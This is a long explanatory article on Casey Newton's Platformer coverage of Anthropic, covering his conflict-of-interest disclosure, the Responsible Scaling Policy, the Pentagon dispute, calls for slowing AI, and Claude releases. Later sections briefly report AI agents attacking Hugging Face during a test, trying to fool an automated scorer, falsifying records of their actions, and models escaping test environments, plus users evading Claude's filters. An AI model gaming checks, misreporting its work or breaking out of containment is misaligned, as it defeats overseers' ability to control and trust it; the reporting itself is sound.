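# Platformer's coverage of Anthropic and safety-focused AI labs

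## Platformer, Anthropic and Newton's disclosure

Platformer is an independent newsletter about technology and democracy. Its editor, Casey Newton, started it in October 2020 after years as Silicon Valley editor of the technology site The Verge, according to Platformer's note on him. Subscriptions provide most of its funding, and *Casey Newton*, the biography on Newton's personal website, puts Platformer's audience at more than 200,000 readers a week. The companies it covers include Anthropic, which develops the AI chatbot Claude. Newton's partner has worked at Anthropic since January 2025, and Newton discloses this at the top of his columns about AI.

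### What Platformer publishes

Newton has written a newsletter since 2017, when he was still at The Verge. He reported scoops when he could get them and filled the other days with analysis of the news. In a Platformer column of 27 April 2026, he admitted that the balance had leaned towards analysis because a daily schedule left little time for "deep digging and phone tag". This matters for the Anthropic coverage because a personal tie bears most on a columnist's judgement. Readers rely on that judgement when a columnist assesses whether a company has kept its word, whereas they can check a report on a leaked memo against the memo itself.

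In the same column, Newton announced a new format. He had been publishing three columns a week. Free subscribers would now get one, and paying subscribers would also get a reporter's notebook on Thursdays and further stories whenever Platformer had something to report. He dropped Side Quests, a long list of links at the foot of each edition, saying that AI tools and the aggregator Techmeme now do that job well enough. He kept Following, a section of short news items he had launched the previous September. Each item covers what happened, why Platformer is watching it and what other people are saying.

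Newton's colleagues Ella Markianos and Lindsey Choo sign many of the Following items, and some editions contain only Following items. On 24 February, Choo and Markianos (2026), in *Following*, covered Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon without Newton. Two months later, Newton and Markianos (2026), in *Following*, shared the byline on an edition led by President Trump's remark that Anthropic was "shaping up". Newton's colleagues therefore sometimes cover Anthropic without his byline, but he still covers the company himself and edits their work.

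### The podcasts

Newton also makes podcasts with Kevin Roose, formerly a technology columnist at The New York Times. The podcasts and Platformer are separate businesses with different owners and funding, though both men's contacts and opinions inform all of them.

The first was Hard Fork, a podcast the Times produced from the autumn of 2022. Newton (2026) writes in *What was Hard Fork?* that he and Roose had pitched a show about cryptocurrency. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few weeks into the run, and AI became the main subject. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google became regular guests, and the hosts questioned them from the start about how they planned to build their systems safely. Much of Newton's access to Anthropic's leaders has therefore come through the podcast he hosted with Roose rather than through the newsletter.

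In June 2026, Roush (2026) reported in *Tech columnist Roose departing NY Times* that Roose would leave the paper in August to start a company with Newton, who would keep writing Platformer. In *Leaving The Times*, Roose wrote that he was leaving because he wanted to "build something we would own", and that Newton's success with Platformer gave him some of the confidence to do so. Hard Fork ended that September. Its successor, Machine Gods, is made by the pair's new company, Machine Gods Media, in partnership with the American public broadcaster NPR. NPR (2026) announced it on 16 September as a twice-weekly video and audio show that would start in October and reach public radio stations early in 2027.

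The move changed the hosts' funding from a newspaper's backing for *Hard Fork* to outside funding raised by Machine Gods Media. *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR* (2026), a summary of the hosts' launch column, lists the supporters as the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation and Emerson Collective. The hosts promised that funders would have no influence on editorial decisions. They expect to earn the rest of their income from advertising, live events and some merchandise. McBride (2026), NPR's public editor, who examines the broadcaster's conduct on behalf of its audience, discussed the arrangement in November in *'Machine Gods,' NPR's new podcast about AI, is a unique business deal*.

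### Anthropic and its first safety policy

According to a New York Times article quoted by Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic because they doubted that the industry was developing AI for the good of humanity. Anthropic's founding argument for building a technology it considers dangerous is roughly that other companies will build very powerful models even if one company abstains. It reasons that dangerous capabilities will appear first in the most advanced models, and that researchers need access to those models to work out how to make them safe, so a cautious company should be among the first to build them.

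Anthropic also argues that if a leading company ships strong models under strict safeguards, customers and governments will come to expect the same of everyone else. It calls this a race to the top. A cautious company at the front makes the whole field safer if rivals copy its safeguards, but if they copy only its speed, the company has added one more fast competitor. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and one of Anthropic's earliest investors, has come to worry about the second outcome. The Times article that Jacobine quotes reported his public fears that Anthropic, and AI generally, is moving too quickly for society to control.

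In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which turned the company's founding argument into commitments that outsiders could hold it to. The policy covered only catastrophic risks, either from people misusing a model, for instance to make a biological weapon, or from a model causing large-scale destruction by acting on its own against its designers' intent. Anthropic based the policy's structure on the biosafety levels that American laboratories follow when they handle dangerous organisms. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) set out the safeguards that a model with a given degree of capability would need.

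Anthropic classified its models at the time as ASL-2, where the requirements were close to what it already did. For ASL-3, it promised unusually strong security and promised not to release a model if expert testers, deliberately trying to misuse it, could show any meaningful risk of catastrophe. Anthropic had not yet written the ASL-4 safeguards. It promised to write them before any of its models reached ASL-3, and warned that the safeguards might depend on unsolved research problems.

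Anthropic's best-known promise was to stop training more powerful models if their capabilities outpaced its safeguards, and to wait until the safeguards caught up. When it announced the policy, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires" such a pause, and the word "implicitly" left it some leeway. The company also called the commitments a best guess that it expected to revise. Its board had to approve any revisions after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees meant to have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic has since revised the commitments, most heavily in 2026.

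Anthropic wrote the thresholds, its own board could change them, and no regulator enforced them, so much of the pressure to keep to them had to come from outsiders who read the documents closely and complained in public. Newton is one of those outsiders and has many readers in the industry.

### What Newton undertakes

Newton's disclosure is in the 21 February 2026 version of Platformer's *Ethics policy*. The first part of the policy applies to everyone who works at Platformer, and the rest covers Newton's own interests, including his connection to Anthropic. He writes that his boyfriend started work there as a software engineer in January 2025, after finding and applying for the job independently of Newton, and that Anthropic did not know about the relationship during the application. The couple got engaged in February 2026.

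Newton promises that, for as long as his partner works at Anthropic, the partner will not give him confidential information about the company or act as a source for his reporting. He adds that the partner's work lies outside Newton's core focus, which is products and policy. The couple live together and share household expenses, but otherwise keep their finances separate.

Readers have to take most of this on trust, as they do with nearly any promise a journalist makes about sources. The policy is also fairly narrow. Its promise about information covers only confidential information, and couples learn a good deal about each other's employers without sharing secrets. Newton also says he will keep writing about Anthropic and tell readers about the tie, rather than leave those stories to Choo, Markianos or anyone else.

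Newton's policy makes the disclosure easy to find. He emails a link to every new subscriber and keeps permanent links on Platformer's home page and in every edition. He also links to it at the top of any column mainly about Anthropic, its competitors or the AI industry, and says he intends to do so even when the column doesn't mention Anthropic. He promises to update the text "whenever circumstances warrant it", and ends the policy by inviting readers to suggest improvements.

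The rule about competitors is easy to overlook, but it may be the most useful part. Somebody whose partner works at Anthropic may have an interest in OpenAI looking reckless, as well as in Anthropic looking careful. For example, Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, from March 2025, compared what several AI companies had asked of the Trump administration. Newton called one of OpenAI's arguments absurd and was sarcastic about Google's wish to avoid liability if someone used its model to create a pathogen. He was gentler with Anthropic, teasing it for wrapping its safety concerns in the language of national security, like a dog owner hiding a pill in peanut butter, and noting that it too had played on fears of the Chinese company DeepSeek. The difference in treatment may well have been fair, but a reader who did not know about Newton's partner would have had no reason to question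 it.

### How the wording changed

That March 2025 column has the longest version of the notice. Newton told readers that the column was about AI, that "my boyfriend works at Anthropic", and that he co-hosted a podcast at The New York Times, which was suing OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright. He also linked to the full policy. The notice thus disclosed two separate ties that could affect his coverage of OpenAI, one to a rival company and one to a newspaper suing it.

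The disclosure became shorter after Newton's engagement. Platformer's *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will* uses the form he has mostly kept since, which says that this is a column about AI and "my fiancé works at Anthropic", followed by a link. It no longer mentions the Times or the lawsuit. Newton's departure from the paper cannot explain this, because his column of 27 April 2026 also leaves out the lawsuit, and in it he was still promising paying subscribers a weekly preview of Hard Fork. He explained many changes to the newsletter that day but did not explain the omission.

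The April notice also opens differently, with "This column touches on AI", because the column was mainly about Platformer's own schedule. Newton's policy may not have strictly required a notice at the top. In practice, he discloses more often than he has promised to. His September farewell to Hard Fork also opened with a notice that the column "mentions AI".

He has also kept to the rule on competitors. The standard notice appears above *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* (Newton, 2026), which is about OpenAI, and *Can Muse make us forget the metaverse?* (Newton, 2026), which is about Meta. The same notice, word for word, appears above *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026), a column prompted by a researcher's public resignation from Anthropic. The drawback of fixed wording is that readers get the same sentence whether the column is about his partner's employer or never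 mentions it, and regular readers probably stop noticing it.

Newsletter readers learned of the tie by March 2025 at the latest, about two months after Newton's partner started work at Anthropic. *Casey Newton*, a copy of the Wikipedia article about him, mentions only his February 2026 announcement on Hard Fork that he was engaged and that his fiancé worked for Anthropic, which could wrongly suggest that he first disclosed the job then. An undated and evidently older copy of Platformer's ethics policy, still on the document-sharing site Notion, has the same rules on gifts, travel, advertising and stocks but doesn't mention Anthropic, so Newton seems to have added the disclosure to an existing policy.

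### Shares and advertising

Newton discloses that he owns no individual stocks. His retirement accounts invest in a wide range of stocks, and he has no control over which ones. He holds stock options in Vox Media, the parent company of The Verge, and says he would gain if Vox were sold or went public.

Platformer takes no payment for coverage, and its staff do no paid consulting or speaking for companies they write about. Those companies cannot advertise in it either, but many other firms that sell AI, or sell to AI companies, can. The March 2025 column carried an advertisement for a NewsGuard service that helps AI companies keep foreign propaganda out of their models' answers, and the April 2026 column carried one for Atlassian's AI product, Rovo.

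The policy does not state whether the partner holds any Anthropic stock or options. Separate finances would limit what Newton himself could gain from them, but the question would still matter for a couple who share a home and plan to marry. In February 2026 any such holding would have been a stake in a private company, hard to sell and hard to value. By late October Anthropic's filing for a public offering was in the news (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*), and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The Times article that Jacobine quotes put the money raised at more than $80 billion, the most in any such offering. On 20 November, Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, wrote that Anthropic now employed a number of new multimillionaires and billionaires. None of this shows what any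 particular engineer owns, but readers might now reasonably want a sentence about Newton's household like the one he wrote about his Vox options.

The February text is out of date in other ways too. It still lists Hard Fork as Newton's current podcast and doesn't mention Machine Gods Media or the foundations that support it. There is no known later version.

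## Platformer on Anthropic's safety promises

In covering Anthropic, Newton keeps returning to the question of whether a company can put safety first and also compete to build the most capable AI. Platformer raised it in the subheadings of the two oldest columns on its Anthropic tag page. One subheading is "What happens when the safety-first AI company decides it needs to go faster?", and the other is about whether responsible scaling policies can "bring the future into alignment". The column on scaling policies is almost certainly no older than September 2023, when Anthropic published its own. It appears below a column on AI that operates a user's computer, which Claude first did in October 2024. The column about going faster is lowest on the page, so it probably came first.

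### The race to the top and its critics

Anthropic's answer is the "race to the top", in which it adopts safety practices and rivals copy them. This works only if the company stays near the front, since few rivals would copy a lab with weak models. The best evidence for it is that rivals adopted policies like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. In October 2026, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, asked why anyone should trust Anthropic. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, replied that its strategy had always been a race to the top, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026).

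Critics, including some former Anthropic employees, think competition weakens such promises. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that every frontier lab underinvests in safety because falling behind would hurt them too much. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said in remarks quoted by Fortune (2026) that its staff understand the dangers well but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no rival would be as responsible. A company that accepts this reasoning has more reason to stay ahead as the technology looks more dangerous and its rivals more careless, so it never finds a good time to slow down.

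### Newton's early view of the industry

Newton started out closer to the critics. In Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little*, from late March 2023, he backed an open letter from more than 1,000 technologists and researchers calling for a pause in developing the most advanced systems. He did so despite knowing that some of the people initially listed as signatories had never signed, and that the main funder of the institute behind the letter was Elon Musk, who had his own AI ambitions. The linguist Emily Bender objected that talk of doom helps AI companies by making their products seem more powerful than they are.

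The letter persuaded Newton anyway, because of what he had seen while covering social media. Lies had spread faster than anyone could moderate them, and networks had become more resilient when they slowed viral posts down. He did not know whether the alarmists were right about AI, but he thought the harms they feared were more likely if the industry kept moving at full speed.

Newton mentioned Anthropic only once in this argument, as the maker of one of the chatbots that had quickly followed ChatGPT. The pause he supported would have covered any developer's language models larger than those already released. Six months later, Anthropic promised much less in its own policy. It committed only to a conditional pause, and it would judge for itself whether the condition had been met.

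By June 2024 Newton had grown more impatient with the people giving the warnings. Eleven current and former OpenAI employees, and two from Google DeepMind, had published a letter complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risk. In Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, he described their complaint as part of a cycle he had seen at Meta, Google and Twitter. A company hires idealists to build safeguards and backs them for a while, then loses interest as commercial pressure grows. Some of them go public. The company then dissolves their team and announces that safety is now everyone's responsibility.

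That is the critics' argument about competition, presented as recent history. Yet Newton found the letter thin because its signatories said little about particular products or what safe development would look like in practice. He admitted that the safety debate had begun to feel "a bit tedious" while the harms of language models were more funny than terrifying. He still thought employees should be free to describe the risks they saw.

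### The Pentagon's ultimatum

In February 2026 Anthropic was the only AI contractor whose models ran on the Pentagon's classified networks, under a $200 million contract. It had set two red lines, barring the military from using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5:01 pm that Friday to drop them and accept "all lawful use".

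If Amodei refused, the Pentagon might force Anthropic to comply under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law for making factories produce munitions. Or it might declare the company a supply chain risk, a label it usually reserves for firms tied to hostile governments. In Platformer's *The authoritarian AI crisis has arrived*, Newton called this pair of threats incoherent, since the first implies that Claude is indispensable and the second that it is too dangerous to buy. In a disclosure that went further than usual, he wrote that he does not consult his fiancé about his columns or show them to him before publication.

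The Pentagon had a serious argument. Unlike the government, Amodei was not elected and cannot be voted out. A supplier that can veto lawful uses of its product has power over defence policy that the public never gave it, and commanders cannot easily plan around a tool whose maker may forbid its use on a mission. One senior official told CNN that legality was the Pentagon's responsibility as the end user. Hegseth reportedly compared Anthropic's terms to a rule against flying a particular aircraft on a particular mission. Newton allowed that the Pentagon's position might sound reasonable at first.

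Newton answered that the military has almost no law to obey. No federal statute covers autonomous weapons and no regulation sets standards for surveillance with AI, so allowing every lawful use means allowing almost anything. This is slightly overstated, because constitutional limits on searches and the laws of war apply whatever tools the military uses. But those rules don't settle whether an agency may use software to read millions of people's posts. Newton cited a current lawsuit in which three labour unions alleged that the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security used AI to scan the social media of visa holders and permanent residents for hostile opinions. He had no comparable example for autonomous weapons.

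Newton wanted Congress to write the missing rules. He agreed with the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who argued in Lawfare that guidelines from Congress would have prevented the threat to use the Defense Production Act. Newton thereby conceded more to the Pentagon than his column's angry tone suggests. If elected lawmakers should set the limits, Anthropic's red lines are a stopgap, and the best defence of them is that Congress has failed to act.

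Google, OpenAI and xAI had all reportedly accepted the new standard. Newton concluded that, in the military at least, the race to the top had ended in "a reversion to the mean". Anthropic's strategy depends on buyers rewarding the stricter supplier, and this buyer was punishing it. Other buyers may have reacted differently. In the subheading of a column soon afterwards, Platformer described Anthropic as shunned by the government but "newly appealing to consumers". The red lines could have been good for business even if no rival adopted them.

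Newton had criticisms of Anthropic. He noted that it had aggressively pursued military contracts even after Trump's re-election, and he mocked the ethics of its partner Palantir, which makes data-analysis software. Claude had also reportedly played an unclear part in the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Newton's other criticism was about the RSP and was unrelated to the military.

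### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

On the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, Anthropic released version 3.0 of the RSP. Newton reported that it dropped a hard commitment not to train more capable models without proven safety measures already in place. He called such promises one of the most effective tools the world once had, and said this one was "definitively off the table". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, had explained the decision to Time magazine by saying, in Newton's paraphrase, that the policy had come to feel like unilateral disarmament.

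Newton was right about the main change, but "hard commitment" overstates how firm the old promise was, since the 2023 announcement had left the pause implicit. RSP 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it no longer commits the company to stop while competitors continue. It also adds regular public risk reports and published safety goals. Newton mentioned new pledges but did not describe them.

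Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, replied to critics of the change that the policy could always be revised. He is right, and Anthropic did not break its own rules by revising it. But Newton was complaining about the loss of a promise to stop, and that loss is the same whether or not the company followed its procedure. Such a promise is worth having only if it holds when stopping would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew it once that was the case.

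Anthropic's founding argument is a better defence. It implies that a careful lab pausing alone would only hand the lead to others. That is coherent, but it means that how much caution Anthropic will insist on now depends partly on how its rivals behave, as the critics had predicted.

### Washington changes its mind

Three months later the administration's view of AI safety had shifted. Trump had revoked Joe Biden's order on safety testing on his first day back in office, and in February 2025 Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. But in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, from May 2026, Newton reported that officials were discussing a formal review of new models before release. Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give the government early access to their models. A Commerce Department centre,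 known as the AI Safety Institute until the administration renamed it in 2025, would conduct the reviews.

Newton attributed the change to Mythos, Anthropic's latest large language model, which was good enough at exploiting software flaws to alarm the government. Mythos had also divided the government. The Pentagon had by then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and government lawyers were defending the decision in court. Some officials were phasing out Anthropic's models over six months while others worked to give more agencies access to them. The White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos from about 50 companies to 120.

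Relations stayed difficult. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's next models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, went offline for several weeks during the summer to comply with export controls. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company told prospective shareholders in October that its stance on safety might bring heightened scrutiny or disproportionate regulation.

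Newton thought officials should have taken the risks seriously all along, but said he would settle for them starting now. He also saw some reason to worry that they would use a licensing system to block models they considered "woke" or to extract favours. He did not connect the episode with the race to the top, though it is some of the better evidence for it. Other developers accepted outside scrutiny after Anthropic built a frightening model and warned people about it, but the pressure seems to have come from a nervous government rather than from admiration for Anthropic's safeguards.

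### Calls for a slowdown

In late July 2026, employees of the leading labs revived the idea that Newton had supported in 2023. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, a letter they signed, "Pacing the Frontier," asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories included Amodei, Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter.

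The request was milder than the one in 2023 because it did not ask anyone to stop yet. Dean Ball, a signatory whom Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, said that most of the signatories Ball knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than the current one.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the labs increasingly agreed that progress might have to slow, but that none could slow down alone without putting itself at a disadvantage. Fortune explained that any scheme would therefore need to verify the slowdown and bind every company at the same time. Some experts have suggested a deal like those on nuclear arms, partly to answer the old objection that a pause would give China the lead. By signing, Kaplan was asking for a way for labs to hold back together, which fits his objection to doing so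 alone when he defended RSP 3.0.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology and business newsletter Stratechery, had described Anthropic's motives less kindly six weeks before the letter. Thompson (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* that the company's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively and even challenge the US government. The argument applies equally to the letter, because a company sure of its good intentions can easily mistake rules that suit it for rules that protect everyone.

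In October, a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared privately with a few congressional offices gave that suspicion some support. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the bill not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino wrote that the draft turned proposals the company had been advocating for months into bill text. He said it left out some of Anthropic's ideas, partly because those on pacing were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become policy.

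Newton took the calls for a slowdown seriously, and the evidence available to him had changed considerably since 2024. On 31 August he wrote about a 91-page report by outside researchers on how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July. He had previously told readers that the agents were after the answer key, but the investigators found that the agents could already work out the answers. Most of those that joined the attack were trying to learn how to fool an automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would check their methods. Agents had also tried to falsify records of what they had done. Newton corrected his earlier account and suggested in his subheading that "maybe we should listen" to an industry begging for a slowdown.

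A week later, Newton (2026) took up the labs' motives in *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab*, a column for paying subscribers. He called frontier labs "lousy messengers" on safety but said it would be foolish to ignore them. The column followed a weekend of worried posts from OpenAI. Pachocki had written that racing ahead at all costs seems absurd to anyone who has grasped the stakes, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Newton accepted that people could reasonably accuse the labs of marketing, shifting blame or seeking rules that favour them. His approach is sensible for warnings, because a self-interested person can still be right about a danger, but it helps less in judging the remedies that labs propose, as the draft bill showed.

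Coxon's resignation post appeared moments before Newton sent that column, and drew 159 million views. On 10 September Newton admitted that the post had made little impression on him at first, since other Anthropic employees had already quit over safety. He attributed his reaction to the bubble he lives in. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, then publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, a colleague quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), added that more senior employees at AI developers were generally more worried.

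Newton thought the public had become readier to hear this, partly because of the Hugging Face attack. He cited a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. He also quoted Sanders on companies losing control of their technology, and said Sanders had spoken "accurately". According to Fortune (2026), though, public opinion had turned against data centres in February and March, and 77% of people in a recent Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about electricity prices. Some of the millions who saw Coxon's post may therefore have been more angry about their bills than afraid of extinction.

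### OpenAI by comparison

Newton's headlines have been harsher about OpenAI. Platformer wrote that "OpenAI is a normal company now", concerned with engagement and growth, and asked what that meant for building AI safely. Another column said Sam Altman's Pentagon deal seemed "too good to be true". In the autumn, Platformer introduced its coverage of a new OpenAI product by noting that safety questions were "still swirling".

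In February 2026, OpenAI dissolved its mission alignment team, which was meant to help ensure that very capable AI benefits humanity, and Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) credited Newton with the story. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic withdrew its pledge, and Newton gave the change three paragraphs in a column that mostly defended the company against the Pentagon. Ordinary news judgement may explain the difference, because Newton had his own reporting on OpenAI, Kaplan had spoken to Time, and Hegseth's threat was urgent. Still, three paragraphs is little coverage for the loss of what Newton himself considered one of the most effective tools available.

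Newton also treated the two companies' security incidents unequally, though with better reason. He wrote several columns about OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's models had also escaped their test environments and compromised at least three organisations, but he mentioned this only in part of a sentence on 10 September. Even Benton agrees that OpenAI's incident was more severe, but attributes the difference partly to luck. Newton was also fair to OpenAI about its response, noting that no law had required it to publish so much and that it had voluntarily given the outside researchers access.

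### After the stock market filing

Anthropic's IPO filing in October nearly settled the question raised by the old subheading about a safety-first company that needs to go faster. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the filing that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals did, but would slow down only if the whole industry did. On this reading, AI that improves itself is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

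Two of Newton's columns from this period cover other subjects. *What Google and Reddit's bad days have in common* (Newton, 2026), published on 29 October, discusses AI search, and *Was 2026 'peak newsletter'?* (Newton, 2026), published on 30 November, discusses newsletters. Newton publishes several times a week, partly for paying subscribers, so these columns don't show that he ignored the filing. The October column contains a detail that helps Anthropic's case. Google had made its new model, Gemini 4 Carbon, available only to cyber defenders, much as Anthropic had restricted Mythos in April. Google may have copied Anthropic's safeguard, or it may have made the same decision independently because it faced the same danger and the same government.

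## Claude releases and interviews with Anthropic staff

Anthropic has twice given Platformer exclusive data on how people use Claude, and several of its staff have been guests on Hard Fork. This access can help readers, because only Anthropic can see what people type into Claude, and its staff can answer questions that outsiders could only guess at. But the company decides what to share and when. A journalist who hopes for another exclusive has a reason to cover the first less critically, and a column built on a company's own figures can become publicity for the company. Platformer's coverage of new Claude models shows some evidence of both the benefits and the risks, although much of it needed no special access.

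### Computer use and the usage data

On 22 October 2024, Anthropic announced that developers and advanced users could have Claude operate other programs for them, for example to collect data from the web and put it in a spreadsheet. Platformer analyzed this public news in a column on AI that operates a computer, with a subheading predicting that "the web is never going to be the same". Axios' *Bots venture beyond the text box* (2024) had a similar tone and quoted Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, as saying that the tool felt like delegating a task rather than managing one.

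The first exclusive came that December, when Platformer introduced readers to Clio, an internal Anthropic tool for spotting abuse and studying how people use Claude, and published usage figures alongside. The blogger onut (2024) quoted several paragraphs of the column in *Clio*. Clio found a group of accounts that had been asking Claude earlier that year for text to push websites up Google's rankings, with prompts worded carefully in an apparent effort to escape Anthropic's normal filters.

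The tool works out what each conversation is about and groups similar ones. It writes a title and summary for each group, then checks them for personal information. It leaves out topics that people rarely discuss, because someone might be identifiable from a very small group. Analysts can then search the groups or browse them on a map.

The column was reporting, and it included a modest admission that the spammers might have got past the ordinary filters. It was also a comfortable story for Anthropic, because search spam is a mild abuse and the company caught it. onut concluded from the column that Clio acts as something close to a conscience. Another reader might have been more struck that Anthropic had built a tool to go through its customers' conversations, even with their names carefully removed.

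Platformer had the story of Clio first, but it did not remain the only source. Anthropic describes Clio on its own website as an attempt to study how people use Claude while preserving their privacy. Constellation Research credited Platformer with highlighting the system but also drew on Anthropic's blog post. It reported that web and mobile app development made up 10.4% of use, and content creation 9.2%.

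Anthropic gave its next big set of usage figures to Axios rather than Platformer. In February 2025 it launched the Economic Index, a study of what people do with Claude at work, through Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). The main finding was that people used AI more as a collaborator than as a helper working alone. Platformer had its second exclusive by that May. According to Platformer's summary, the data showed that AI was both automating human labour, by doing some tasks outright, and augmenting it, by helping people with others. People were also increasingly using AI to educate themselves, according to the summary.

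Newton probably didn't get this access through his partner, who started at Anthropic the month after the Clio column appeared. The company was also favouring Axios. Readers learned something they could not have learned without Anthropic's cooperation, but no journalist could check the numbers, which is the more serious weakness. As Axios pointed out, only AI providers can directly see what people do with their tools. Whether a conversation counts as automating a job or assisting with one depends on definitions, which Anthropic wrote. It also sorted the conversations and chose who would publish the result first.

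### Short items and first-person columns

Platformer mostly gave new Claude models little prominence, which suggests that it was not mainly a channel for Anthropic. In May 2025, it announced Claude 4 in the subheading of a column about OpenAI's plans for a device designed by Jony Ive, after the word "PLUS", which it uses for secondary items. It did the same that autumn with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

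Google's Gemini 3 was also a secondary item in Platformer, as was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 2026, according to *Casey Newton*, the site's page for his columns. OpenAI's video generator Sora 2, however, got a hands-on piece. Platformer seems to give a product a whole column when it does something new that readers can see, which a better model often doesn't.

In January 2026, Newton wrote two columns about using Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for giving Claude jobs to do on a computer. In the first, *The project that turned me into a Claude Code believer*, he extended his usual disclosure to explain why he was writing the column. He had seen a surge of enthusiasm on social media over the holidays and wondered how much Claude had improved since he last tried it a year earlier.

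He described the website he wanted in plain English and had a working prototype within a couple of minutes. After about an hour he had a finished site that updated automatically with recent columns and podcast episodes, and he cancelled a Squarespace account that cost him almost $200 a year. He also quoted Jaana Dogan, a principal engineer at Google, who wrote that Claude Code had produced in an hour what her team built the previous year.

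Newton mentioned that his partner had installed Claude Code on his computer over the break and suggested the terminal program he ran it in. This didn't break his ethics policy, which rules out confidential information and using his partner as a source, but it was still a way for the relationship to affect the coverage. A columnist whose partner worked at Google might well have spent that weekend using Google's coding tool and written about that instead.

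A week later, in Platformer's *Claude Code for writers*, Newton conceded that the edition might read as "wide-eyed Claude-glazing". He told readers worried about this to substitute OpenAI's Codex or Google's Antigravity, which he said should be able to build software of similar quality. He seems to have said this as a courtesy rather than because he had compared the tools.

The column is more useful when Newton describes what Claude did for him. Claude exported 818 editions of Platformer into a searchable archive in less than half an hour, something he had wanted for nearly five years. He admitted that he didn't understand the code, and that adding a blog to his website had taken half a day because Claude worked slowly in his browser and asked for permission at every step. Newton listed the permission requests among the tool's shortcomings, though in a column about safety he might have counted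 them as a strength.

### The Mythos column

In Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, published on 7 April 2026, Newton covered the official announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic said was too dangerous to release to the public. Anthropic had accidentally revealed the model two weeks earlier through a badly configured publishing system. Alongside the announcement, it launched Project Glasswing, which gave more than 40 large technology companies early access so that they could find and patch flaws in their own systems and in open-source software that much of the internet depends on. Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and Broadcom were among the first partners. Anthropic offered participants $100 million in usage credits and gave another $4 million to open-source security work.

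According to Anthropic, Mythos had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, had been missed by 5 million automated tests. Anthropic's researchers attributed the danger largely to better reasoning. Existing models could find serious flaws, but Mythos might find five in one program and combine them into a single new attack. Newton also noted that Mythos had no special training in hacking. Its abilities came from general improvements that every other lab was pursuing, so similar models would probably follow.

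He wanted to see what cybersecurity experts outside Anthropic thought, both because critics have often accused AI labs of using ominous warnings as a strange form of marketing and because his fiancé works at the company. He made good use of this conflict of interest, which led him to do more reporting and to tell readers why.

Alex Stamos, who once led security at Facebook and is now chief product officer at the security firm Corridor, told Platformer's Casey Newton that Glasswing was "a big deal, and really necessary". Stamos expected open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to catch up at finding bugs in about six months. He said ransomware gangs could then find and exploit flaws cheaply, without leaving traces for the police. Newton wrote that Glasswing participants broadly agreed, and quoted Anthony Grieco, Cisco's chief security and trust officer, saying that AI had crossed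 a threshold.

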